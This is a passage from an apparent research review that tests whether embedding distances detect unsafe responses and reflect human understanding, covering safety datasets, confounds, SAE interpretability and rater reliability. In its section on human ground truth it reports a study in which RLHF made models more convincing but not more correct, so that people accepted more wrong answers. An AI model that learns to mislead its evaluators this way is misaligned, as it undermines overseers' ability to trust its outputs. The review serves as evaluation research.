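The embeddings contain information about safety that distance from the safe average does not capture. Three methods were tested on the same embeddings, from the larger Qwen model on PKU-SafeRLHF. The safe average alone gave an AUC of 0.481, and subtracting the unsafe average raised it to 0.738. A linear classifier, which learns a weight for each number in the embedding from labelled examples, reached 0.843. Similarly, Cao found that new weights recovered information about negation that the plain cosine barely reflected.

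The distance did so badly because the safe and unsafe averages pointed in nearly the same direction in every combination, with cosines of 0.825 to 0.999. The unsafe average often extended farther along that direction, as in the example with lengths 0.6 and 0.7. The sign of the measured gap predicted whether the AUC would be above or below 0.5 in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in the other two the gap was almost zero.

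The difference of averages also carried over partly to new data. When Kadadekar computed it on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC was above chance in all 24 tests, but only 0.532 to 0.698. Using the safe average instead gave AUCs of 0.253 to 0.544. The direction from unsafe to safe is therefore partly shared between collections, but a good result on one is a poor guide to performance on another.

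### Prompts and length can pass for safety

These scores could have looked much better without the control for prompts. People who ask how to build a weapon get unsafe answers more often than people who ask for a recipe, so a method can predict whether a response is labeled safe from the topic alone. Kadadekar tested this by embedding only the prompts and comparing each embedding with the average for prompts that led to safe responses and the average for prompts that led to unsafe ones.

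On the full collections, the prompts alone gave AUCs of 0.679 to 0.731 for BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 for PKU-SafeRLHF. A method could therefore appear to distinguish safe from unsafe responses better than the difference of averages did in the controlled test, without using the responses at all. On the matched prompts, the AUC fell to 0.522 to 0.548 for BeaverTails and to 0.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses in a pair have the same prompt and so get the same score.

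Keeping test prompts out of the training data doesn't solve this problem, because a classifier that has learned to associate weapons with unsafe answers can apply that association to a new weapons question. In Aegis, where the prompts were not matched, the prompts alone still gave an AUC of 0.621 to 0.649. Part of the high AUC for the difference of averages on Aegis may therefore come from the prompts.

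Response length is a second confound, and matching the prompts doesn't remove it. Length alone did better than the safe-average rule in all eight combinations on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis, and the rule never beat it by more than 0.016 on BeaverTails. A classifier using 12 simple style features, such as length, punctuation and capital letters, did better than the rule in all 12 combinations. Evaluators should therefore check how well character count alone predicts safety before reporting that distance from safe examples predicts it.

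The difference of averages and the linear classifier both beat the 12 style features on every collection, so they use information that those features don't capture. Some or all of that information may still be about style.

### What happens at a 5% false-safe rate

The table shows how many safe test responses each score accepted at Kadadekar's 5% false-safe threshold. A random score would accept about 5% of them.

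| Collection | Safe responses accepted, safe average | Safe responses accepted, difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7% to 8.2% | 6.7% to 9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9% to 6.1% | 15.3% to 26.3% |
| Aegis | 0.4% to 4.5% | 18.9% to 29.1% |

Suppose a filter using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 receives 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe responses like those in PKU-SafeRLHF. At the rates measured on the test set, the safe-average rule would accept 61 safe responses and 64 unsafe ones, so about half of the accepted responses would be unsafe. The difference of averages would accept 170 safe and 52 unsafe responses, lowering the unsafe share to 23%. But it would also reject 830 safe responses, which makes even this better score unusable as the only filter for a chatbot that has to answer most questions.

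On BeaverTails, the difference of averages has a higher AUC than the safe average with every encoder, but its advantage at this threshold is small and uncertain. Ranking may improve mostly among responses that a strict filter would reject anyway.

### Can unlabelled responses replace unsafe ones?

Unsafe examples can be hard to collect, but a company may have many unlabelled responses. If a share π of these are unsafe, their average is μₘ = (1 − π)μₛ + πμᵤ, and subtracting it from the safe average gives

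μₛ − μₘ = π(μₛ − μᵤ).

This points in the same direction as the difference of averages, so in theory no unsafe labels are needed. But it is only π times as long. If 5% of the responses are unsafe, a twentieth of the difference remains, and an accidental difference between the labelled safe responses and the safe ones in the unlabelled pool can hide it.

Kadadekar found that this accidental difference was large. The distance between the averages of two samples of safe responses was 0.64 to 1.40 times the distance between the safe and unsafe averages, partly because the two samples covered different prompts. When 29% to 57% of the responses in the pool were unsafe, the unlabelled reference still gave AUCs of 0.563 to 0.710. When only 5% were unsafe, the AUCs fell to between 0.460 and 0.563.

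Using 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses from other prompts instead gave AUCs of 0.571 to 0.791. A company whose model is rarely unsafe would therefore gain more from labelling a few hundred unsafe responses than from averaging its ordinary traffic.

### Unfamiliar text is not always unsafe

More refined methods also learn only from safe examples, using anomaly detection to flag whatever differs from ordinary safe text. Some do far better than the safe-average rule. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) measured distance from the average of 10,000 safe texts. Euclidean distance separated the safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944.

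The Mahalanobis distance of an embedding h from an average μ is

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where Σ is a table of how the safe embeddings vary and vary together. It measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. A shift of 0.05 is half a standard deviation where safe texts typically vary by 0.1, but five standard deviations where they vary by 0.01. A plain distance treats both shifts alike.

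Ganguly and colleagues' full method compares a new prompt with its nearest neighbours among about 40,000 safe examples, using three encoders. Its better version had AUCs of 0.963 to 0.994 on six collections of toxic and hateful text. It did much worse on harmful prompts from BeaverTails (0.608 to 0.728) and XSTest (0.580 to 0.679), which tests whether a filter distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming.

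The high scores are hard to interpret because the harmful prompts came from each benchmark and the safe ones from the general collection. For example, the method reached 0.995 on policy violations involving code and 0.997 on those involving human resources, but a detector that only identified prompts about code or personnel could also do well on these tests. The method probably doesn't rely on topic alone, because it had an AUC of 0.911 to 0.934 on OR-Bench, which tests whether filters reject harmless prompts that seem risky. However, these results are for prompts, and an unsafe response may look no more unusual than a safe response to the same question.

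Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measured what happens when harmless text is unfamiliar. They used a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally, at the end of its own response. One of their detectors groups safe responses into clusters and measures a new response's distance from the nearest cluster's centre, using only features that are often active in safe text. On the five larger models, it reached AUCs of 0.856 to 0.937 without any unsafe examples, while a classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples reached 0.972 to 0.993.

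When they added harmless text from two sources the detector had not seen, its AUC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. In the worst case, the detector usually gave harmless text a higher anomaly score than unsafe text. As in Kadadekar's tests, a small number of unsafe examples made a large difference. Adjusting the scores within each cluster with 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones restored the AUC to at least 0.962.

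### Refusals are easier to separate

Other work seems to contradict the finding that safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt lie close together. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, embedded many responses by one model to each risky prompt. For most prompts, the unsafe responses formed compact clusters largely separate from the safe ones. *SafeRI* (2026) tested a hidden-state classifier on the beginnings of safe and unsafe answers to identical prompts. It caught 92% of the unsafe answers, and 88.5% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

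The difference probably comes from the kind of safe response each study used. Most safe responses in Hajra and colleagues' study were refusals, and the safe answers in *SafeRI* refused or redirected the request. A refusal differs from a helpful answer in wording and content, whether or not the answer is dangerous. In Kadadekar's test data, at most 5.1% of the safe responses in any collection began with a standard refusal, so his methods mostly had to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

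A safe prototype built from refusals might well separate refusals from unsafe answers. But "No more than 4 grams in 24 hours" would also be far from the prototype, because it is an answer rather than a refusal. Such a score would be useful for checking whether a model refused a request it should refuse, but not for checking whether an answer to an ordinary medical question was safe.

### Classifiers trained on embeddings

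Training a classifier on safe and unsafe examples avoids the problem of the missing direction. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) used this approach to screen prompts before they reach a language model. They embedded each prompt with a small encoder and compared seven types of classifier. The AUCs ranged from 0.969 to 0.990, and the best classifier caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts. Even logistic regression, which uses a learned weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, reached an AUC of 0.984.

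These figures also depend on where the prompts came from. All the harmless prompts came from one collection, AlpacaEval, and all the harmful ones came from others. Taking the harmful test prompts from different collections than the harmful training prompts made the test harder, but a classifier could still do well by recognising the style of AlpacaEval. At the default threshold, the classifier also missed all 60 harmful requests that were framed to look harmless. Screening prompts is also a different task from judging responses, because a harmful prompt can receive a safe response.

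Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that such separations can be very misleading. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of seven language models, using harmless prompts from one collection and harmful prompts from another. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same two collections, but fell to between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two collections not used in training. Simple classifiers that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well on the original collections, with most results above 95%.

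Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make a bomb. The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When the researchers rephrased the harmless prompts without the original sentence patterns, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had evidently learned the form of the harmful prompts more than their content.

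More varied training data gives better results. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compiled 18 collections of prompts and repeatedly trained a classifier with one collection left out. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections but 0.912 on collections the classifier had not seen. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so the first classifier could have used information about the source. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.80 to 0.98 on nine left-out collections with a Llama model.

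These AUCs are compatible with Wang and colleagues' near-zero accuracies because accuracy depends on a threshold. If all the scores shift on a new collection, a classifier can miss every harmful prompt and still rank many of them above harmless ones. Hidden states thus seem to hold information about harmfulness that carries over to new sources, but less than tests on familiar sources suggest. The same caution applies to embeddings from text encoders.

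Distances can read out some of this information if they have both kinds of example and suitable weights. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, compared each prompt's hidden states with a safe average and an unsafe average. When the two averages share the same table Σ, the difference between the squared Mahalanobis distances is

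d²(h, μᵤ) − d²(h, μₛ) = 2hᵀ Σ⁻¹(μₛ − μᵤ) + constant.

Without Σ⁻¹, this score ranks prompts exactly as the difference of averages does. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that normally vary a lot, much as when a linear classifier learns its own weights.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured the gain with F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. On the last layer of four language models, Euclidean distance scored 75.0 to 83.6 out of 100, and Mahalanobis distance scored 84.2 to 89.4. Combining several layers raised the Mahalanobis scores to between 86.0 and 90.2. Each score is an average over eight collections of prompts, and the classifiers trained on labelled examples from only one of them.

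## Do distances capture what people can understand?

Even if an embedding distance separates safe responses from unsafe ones, that does not show whether people can understand them. Evaluators who want to use a distance to measure human interpretability have to treat three questions separately: whether a text resembles one that a person wrote, whether readers find it clear and sufficient, and whether readers can name the difference that produces the distance.

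In an example from *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021), someone asks whether the girl in a picture is happy, and the answer is yes. Either her big smile or the goal her team has just scored could justify this answer. If an annotator wrote an explanation about the smile, one about the goal may get a low similarity score even though readers find it just as good. The score also doesn't show the difference a reader would name, which is that one explanation cites a sign of happiness and the other its cause.

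### Finding the word that does not belong

Researchers compared computed scores with human understanding before today's encoders existed. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) studied topic models, which find recurring themes in a collection of documents. A topic model represents each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words in new documents, and assumed the topics would make sense to people.

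In the word-intrusion test, a reader sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Given "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", most people quickly pick out "apple". If the topic has no clear theme, readers can only guess, and about one in six will find the intruder. The score, called model precision, is the share of readers who find it. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and 87.5% of readers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic.

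The topic-intrusion test checks whether a model assigns sensible topics to a document. Readers see the document's title and opening sentences, along with four topics of eight words each. Three are the topics with the most weight in the document according to the model, and the intruder is a topic with little weight. Each reader's choice gets the score

log(weight of the true intruder) − log(weight of the chosen topic).

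A reader who finds the intruder scores 0. If the intruder has a weight of 0.01 and the reader chooses a topic with a weight of 0.20, the score is −3.0. The final score is the average over all readers.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and paid eight online workers to do each task. The correlated topic model, which allows topics to tend to occur together, ranked the words of new documents best in five of the six combinations of article source and topic count. But it generally scored worst on both of the workers' tasks.

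The correlated model predicted words only slightly better than latent Dirichlet allocation, a simpler model that usually did best on word intrusion. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave each word about 4% more probability. Word intrusion may also have been harder for the correlated model because, as Chang and colleagues point out, an intruder could come from a closely related topic.

Predictive fit is not an embedding distance, so the result applies to embeddings only by analogy. But the study also scored the similarity of words using a dictionary's network of senses. The average similarity of a topic's words correlated at only 0.109 with model precision, so words that were closer by this measure were hardly easier for people to recognise as a group.

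### Resemblance to human explanations

In intrusion tests, such as Nam and colleagues' odd-one-out task with whole texts, people have to use what they have understood. Studies of generated explanations more often rely on ratings. Kayser and colleagues collected ratings of 3,566 explanations from four systems that answer questions about images. Raters first answered each question themselves, then judged on a four-step scale whether the explanation justified the answer. The table shows Spearman correlations between these ratings and similarity to a human-written explanation.

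| Measure | All | Photographs (VQA-X) | Statements about images (e-SNLI-VE) | Film scenes (VCR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR (matching words, stems and synonyms) | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT (a trained similarity model) | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

BERTScore had the highest overall rank correlation with raters' scores among ten measures, but at 0.293 it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranks. METEOR, which does not use embeddings, did almost as well. The overall figure may overstate the agreement, because it is higher than the figures for two of the three collections. Raters also gave the explanations of photographs higher scores on average, so part of the correlation may come from differences between the collections. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the measures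 did worst on film scenes because those questions allow more kinds of explanation.

Raters also found fault with some of the human-written explanations, answering "no" or "weak no" for 8.6% of them in VQA-X, 12.1% in VCR and 17.2% in e-SNLI-VE. Close resemblance to one of these doesn't show that a generated explanation is good.

These systems are now old, but the same problem appeared with text-only questions when raters judged several qualities separately. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 3 on grammar, factuality, new information, sufficiency and conciseness. On commonsense questions, BERTScore and BLEU agreed well with the ratings of grammar but clearly disagreed with those of sufficiency and conciseness.

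One of the paper's methods rewrote a language model's explanations, shortening them by more than 40% on average. Their conciseness rating rose from 1.73 to 2.59, close to the 2.60 for human-written explanations, while BERTScore rose only from 84.4 to 85.0. A system trained on explanations from the same dataset had the highest BERTScore, 87.7, but a conciseness rating of just 1.84. It had probably learned how the reference explanations were worded.

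BERTScore did better at comparing whole methods. On sufficiency, it ranked the six automatic methods in the same order as the raters did, except that it swapped the last two (rank correlation 0.94). On conciseness, the correlation was 0.60. Six methods is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that a score can help a developer choose between systems and still be unreliable for finding the particular explanation that confuses a reader.

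### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave systems that answer questions about images either a colour picture or a grey version of it. They used only cases where a system answered correctly from the colour picture and wrongly from the grey one. Participants always saw the picture in colour and did not know that the system might have seen it in grey. When asked what season a photograph showed, one system answered "summer" from the colour version and mentioned green grass. From the grey version it answered "fall" and gave as its reason that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although it could not have seen any green.

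Participants rated the systems from 1 to 5 on several abilities and on overall competence. Most gave the highest rating to systems that had seen colour and the lowest to systems that had seen grey. The average BERTScore of the explanations, compared with human-written ones, barely changed:

| System and dataset | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, CLEVR-X | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Uni-NLX, CLEVR-X | 0.75 | 0.74 |
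| NLX-GPT, VQA-X | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| PJ-X, VQA-X | 0.71 | 0.70 |

This comparison somewhat exaggerates BERTScore's failure. Participants were rating the systems, and the ratings also dropped in a separate group that saw the answers without explanations. Much of the drop was therefore a reaction to wrong answers, which BERTScore did not take into account. Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, so these averages cannot show how well the measure ranked individual explanations. Even so, explanations of wrong answers resembled the human-written ones about as closely as explanations of right answers did, so an evaluator who saw only the BERTScores would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

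Human ratings can also be misleading. When systems were given only grey pictures, their average competence ratings were 1.60 to 1.91 without explanations and 1.88 to 2.21 with them. The explanations made the systems look more capable even though all of these answers were wrong.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, distinguishes between plausible, useful and faithful explanations. People find a plausible explanation coherent and understandable, a useful one helps them reach a goal such as a better decision, and a faithful one reflects how the model arrived at its answer. The mention of green trees may sound plausible, but it hides that the system could not see colour.

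Researchers still use BERTScore as evidence that explanations are plausible. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024; reprinted as a chapter of Sun's thesis) uses it to measure similarity to human-written explanations "as an approximation of plausibility to humans". The paper also reports human ratings, so its case does not depend on BERTScore alone. *G-Refer* (2025) likewise uses BERTScore, alongside grades from a language model, to evaluate explanations of recommendations.

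### A better result for cosine

Newer encoders may do better than BERTScore, particularly on longer texts. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, tested cosine similarity on narratives of about ten sentences that explain predictions about football awards, credit risk and students' results. A method called SHAP calculates how much each input, such as the number of goals, raised or lowered the prediction. A language model then turns the four most important contributions into a story for ordinary readers.

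The research team and GPT-4o each wrote narratives for the same 60 predictions. For each human narrative, the team checked whether the most similar generated narrative explained the same prediction. It did in 42 of the 60 cases using cosine similarity from a leading encoder of the time, and in 29 using BLEURT. Choosing at random among the 20 narratives on the same subject would give the right one in about three cases.

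This is good evidence that the cosine reflects content in some detail. However, narratives about the same prediction tend to mention the same inputs, so an encoder could match them by those inputs alone, even if its embeddings didn't capture the claims about each input.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by reversing the order of importance and the direction of every contribution before a language model wrote the narrative. A narrative might then claim that scoring two goals had hurt a team's chances of an award. Across four language models, the average cosine similarity to the human narratives was 0.92 to 0.93 before the reversal and fell by only 0.002 to 0.011 after it. The models restored the original direction in 15% to 31% of cases, so complete reversals might have lowered the similarity somewhat more.

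The cosine fell in every comparison, so it reflected the change across 60 narratives. But repeating the original experiment with GPT-4o moved the average cosine by up to 0.004. With differences this small, the cosine would be a poor way to tell whether a single narrative had the facts backwards. A language model that extracted the order and direction of the contributions did much better, finding errors in all 60 narratives of a similarly altered set and wrongly flagging only one of 53 correct ones.

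Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also point out that a low BLEURT score does not show whether a narrative is badly written or wrong. Cosine similarity has the same limitation. A fall of 0.005 does not show that goals helped in one story and hurt in the other, though a reader who compared the two could name that difference immediately.

### Features inside a language model

Researchers who study how language models work face a similar problem when they use sparse autoencoders. These networks break down a model's internal activity into many features, each active on some pieces of text. One feature might respond to web addresses. Many features have no obvious meaning, so researchers need a way to score how understandable each one is.

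*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the intrusion test for this purpose. An evaluator sees five short passages with some words highlighted and tries to find the intruder, the one passage that does not activate the feature. Guessing finds it 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and averaged 65%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

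They also tried a cheaper score based on all-MiniLM-L6-v2. For a new passage q that activates the feature, it is

Δ = (average cosine of q with activating passages) − (average cosine of q with other passages).

For a passage that does not activate the feature, the subtraction is reversed. If the encoder places the passages that activate a feature close together, these differences tend to be positive. Paulo and Belrose used the differences to compute an AUC for each feature and compared it with their own scores on the intruder task. They did the same for three methods that use a language model.

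| Method | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Language model finds the intruder | 0.84 |
| Language model reads a description and judges highlighted words | 0.69 |
| Language model reads a description and judges whole passages | 0.50 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.48 |

With 56 features, the 95% interval is about 0.25 to 0.66 for embedding similarity and 0.74 to 0.90 for the best method, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the best method had an advantage because it did exactly the same task as the humans. When the language model had to judge whole passages from a description, it did barely better than the embeddings.

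Paulo and Belrose suspect that the encoder gives too little weight to the words on which the feature is active. Their passages were 32 tokens long, so averaging gave each token only 1/32 of the weight. The table supports this explanation, because the two best methods both emphasized particular words. A larger encoder might do better, but it would still have to identify which words matter.

Another way to score a feature is to look at the words it makes the model more likely to produce. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the cosines between the embeddings of the ten tokens that a feature promotes most. It treats a high cosine as a sign that the model represents the tokens as closely related, and uses similar spelling, as in "http" and "https", as a proxy for what people expect. But spelling can capture only part of what people expect. In Chang and colleagues' example,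 "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow" form an obvious group even though they are spelled differently.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests directly whether a description helps people. Three annotators read a description of a feature and two similar texts, then chose which text they thought activated the feature. With descriptions from the paper's method, they were right on an average of 43.67 of 50 features, compared with 31.67 for an older method and 25 for guessing. An evaluator could test a distance in the same way. Some readers would describe the difference between two groups of texts that lie far apart, and others would use the description to sort new texts into the groups. If these readers could not sort the texts correctly, the distance would be measuring something people cannot describe.

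### What people look for across many outputs

Developers often need to understand how a model's outputs vary, as well as whether a single text is clear. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. The interviewees often spoke of similarity and diversity but had no shared way to measure either in text. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido, and she wondered whether such stories counted as similar. As with any judgement of similarity, the answer depends on the purpose of the comparison.

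The interviewees wanted to know what a typical output looked like, how widely the outputs varied, where they diverged and which ones were outliers. Reif and colleagues describe outliers as rare and "disproportionately important for reliability and safety", though they do not rank these concerns. Most interviewees often started with automatic measures but usually ended up judging a prompt by reading its outputs, typically five to ten at a time.

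Reading many outputs one by one is difficult, so Reif and colleagues built a tool that draws them as one graph. Each output is a path through the graph, and the tool merges words that are identical or have similar embeddings in context. Online participants answered questions using either the graph or a plain list of the outputs.

| Task | More accurate view | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
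| Decide which of two sets is more diverse | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | List | 5.7 points |
| Find differences between two sets of 20 outputs | List | 10 points |

The graph helped people judge overall variety, but the list was better for details, such as spotting an output that made no sense in the setting. The graph differs from the list in its layout as well as in merging words, so the embeddings may not be the only reason it was worse for details. But if the encoder gave "withhold" and "administer" similar embeddings in the same context, the graph could merge them into a single point and hide a difference that matters for safety.

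The result on diversity is also limited, because Reif and colleagues counted the set generated at the higher temperature as more diverse. In one of their examples, a model that was asked for a Greek god answered Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and varied only the phrasing. The graph may therefore have helped people see differences in wording more than differences in content.

### Why an average hides outliers

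An average distance is even less suitable than the graph for finding a rare output. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 outputs lie at a distance of 0.10 from a reference answer, and one dangerous output lies at 0.90. The average is

(999 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 0.1008.

A set of harmless outputs that all lie at 0.11 would have a higher average and look worse.

Averaging the distances between all pairs of outputs has the same problem. A single outlier among n outputs belongs to only 2/n of the pairs, which is 10% for 20 outputs but 0.2% for 1,000. If ordinary outputs lie 0.10 apart and the outlier lies 0.90 from each of them, the average for 1,000 outputs rises only from 0.10 to 0.1016.

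Reporting the largest distance along with the average would reveal this outlier, but only because it lies so far from the others. In Frias's audit, changing "withhold" to "administer" produced a cosine distance of only 0.04. A nurse would call an output with this reversal an outlier because of what it tells her to do, but if the other outputs lie at 0.10, it is the closest to the reference. It lowers the average slightly and doesn't change the maximum.

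Reading a small sample is not a reliable alternative. If one output in 100 is dangerous, someone who reads ten has about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous one, and would have to read about 300 for a 95% chance. Reading the most distant outputs first would find some failures much sooner, but would leave reversals like this one until last.

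## How reliable are the human judgements used as ground truth?

Most tests of embedding distances compare them with human judgements. People can be wrong and often disagree, but an evaluator still has to consult them at some point. The embeddings of "5 mg" and "5 g" of morphine are lists of numbers, and you can't tell from them alone that one of the doses could kill. The difference matters because of what morphine does to the body and because people want patients to live. A model can learn which differences matter only from texts or labels in which people have expressed this. After interviewing researchers, Reif and colleagues similarly concluded that somebody has to decide which features of the outputs should vary before an automatic measure of variation means anything.

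People don't have to make every judgement themselves. Once they have decided that a changed dose matters, a program can compare the doses. Running code shows whether it works, and watching patients measure out a medicine shows whether they understood the leaflet. When such a fact or outcome is available, it is better ground truth than an opinion about it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes what can happen when a model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers based on whether people approve of them rather than whether they are correct. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks with known solutions. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions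 and 18.3% for the programs.

### Noticing a problem and recognising a danger

Readers can find a text easy to understand and still miss what is wrong with it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked four physicians to judge 150 answers that a language model had written to real patients' questions. The physicians rated 44% of the answers as low in accuracy. Lay participants then read some of these answers, mixed with answers from doctors. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of the low-accuracy answers at 4.56 and of the doctors' answers at 4.32. They also found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and often said they would follow them.

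An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes", so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than dangerous. The model was also an older one. But the result shows that human interpretability and safety salience need separate ratings, because the answers that readers found easiest to understand included many that physicians did not trust.

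Lay readers catch some errors in health advice but miss others. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice, five of them inaccurate. Most participants rejected the inaccurate advice about heartburn, a rash and a child's fever. For chest pain and for a headache with visual disturbance, only 41.7% rejected it, and 35.7% thought the headache advice was accurate. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the advice themselves without a clinician, which makes these figures less certain.

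Experts also miss dangers when they read quickly. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four replies contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of these on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one reply treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed.

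When individual readers miss most errors, adding readers and taking a majority vote makes misses more common. If each reader independently misses an error with a probability of 2/3, the majority of a panel of five misses it 79% of the time. Flagging a text whenever at least one of the five readers objects would miss the error only (2/3)⁵, or 13%, of the time. The second rule raises more false alarms, and its benefit would be smaller in practice because real readers tend to overlook the same things. For rare dangers, though, an evaluator should at least look again at every text that even one competent reader flagged.

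Omissions are especially hard to notice because, as *For the record* (2026) points out, the reader has to recognise what is absent. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found in *First, do NOHARM* that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in medical advice from AI systems.

Wu and colleagues designed their test so that nobody has to notice what an AI response leaves out. Before scoring any responses, they listed the actions a physician might take in each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated how much benefit or harm each action would bring, including the harm of omitting it. A response that lacks an essential action then loses marks automatically. Each of the 4,249 actions received three ratings, and the raters were within two points of one another on 95.5% of the actions that were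 clearly appropriate or inappropriate. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement and apparently excludes the borderline actions, where experts would disagree most.

The reliability of expert judgements depends on what the experts are asked, as well as on their skill. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* tested chatbots' advice on shingles and found the same median accuracy score, 4.00, for every chatbot. Yet 66 of the 230 answers were potentially unsafe, often because they didn't tell patients with warning signs to seek further care. An embedding distance that matched the accuracy scores perfectly could still have missed these answers.

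### Raters respond to style

Readers who lack the time or knowledge to check a text's content often judge it by its form. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. When the machine texts came from GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, people were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. In a sample of their explanations, 47% of the remarks were about form, such as spelling and tone, and 25% were about content. People disagreed about whether features such as formality suggested a human or a machine. Brief training raised accuracy to 55% at best.

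Other judges are far better at telling whether a person or a model wrote a text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the majority vote of five people who often wrote with language models misjudged one of 300 articles, although the texts came from much newer models. Because evaluators know who wrote each text, they can test how well people recognise authorship before relying on their judgements. They can test safety judges in the same way if some of the texts contain errors they have already confirmed.

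Style can also hide factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, then compared crowdworkers' error labels with their own careful labels. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in the assertive answers. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. The correlation alone doesn't show assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

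In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the question. A bad overall impression evidently affected their other ratings, as seems to have happened when the schoolchildren in Campbell and Fiske's example rated one another's courtesy and honesty.

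Later results are mixed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Denecke and Gabarron found that a confident tone made little difference to trust, but their participants thought the chatbot sounded confident whether or not it hedged, so the comparison was a weak test of tone. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, but the margin of error was 13 points, so they may have had no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that harm ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points out of 100 between two wordings of the same prompt. It tested only 15 people and two pairs of prompts, and only one pair showed a clear shift.

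These biases can make an embedding distance look more accurate than it is. Encoders are also sensitive to style, so distances can match human ratings because both depend on formality or length.

### Disagreement over safety labels

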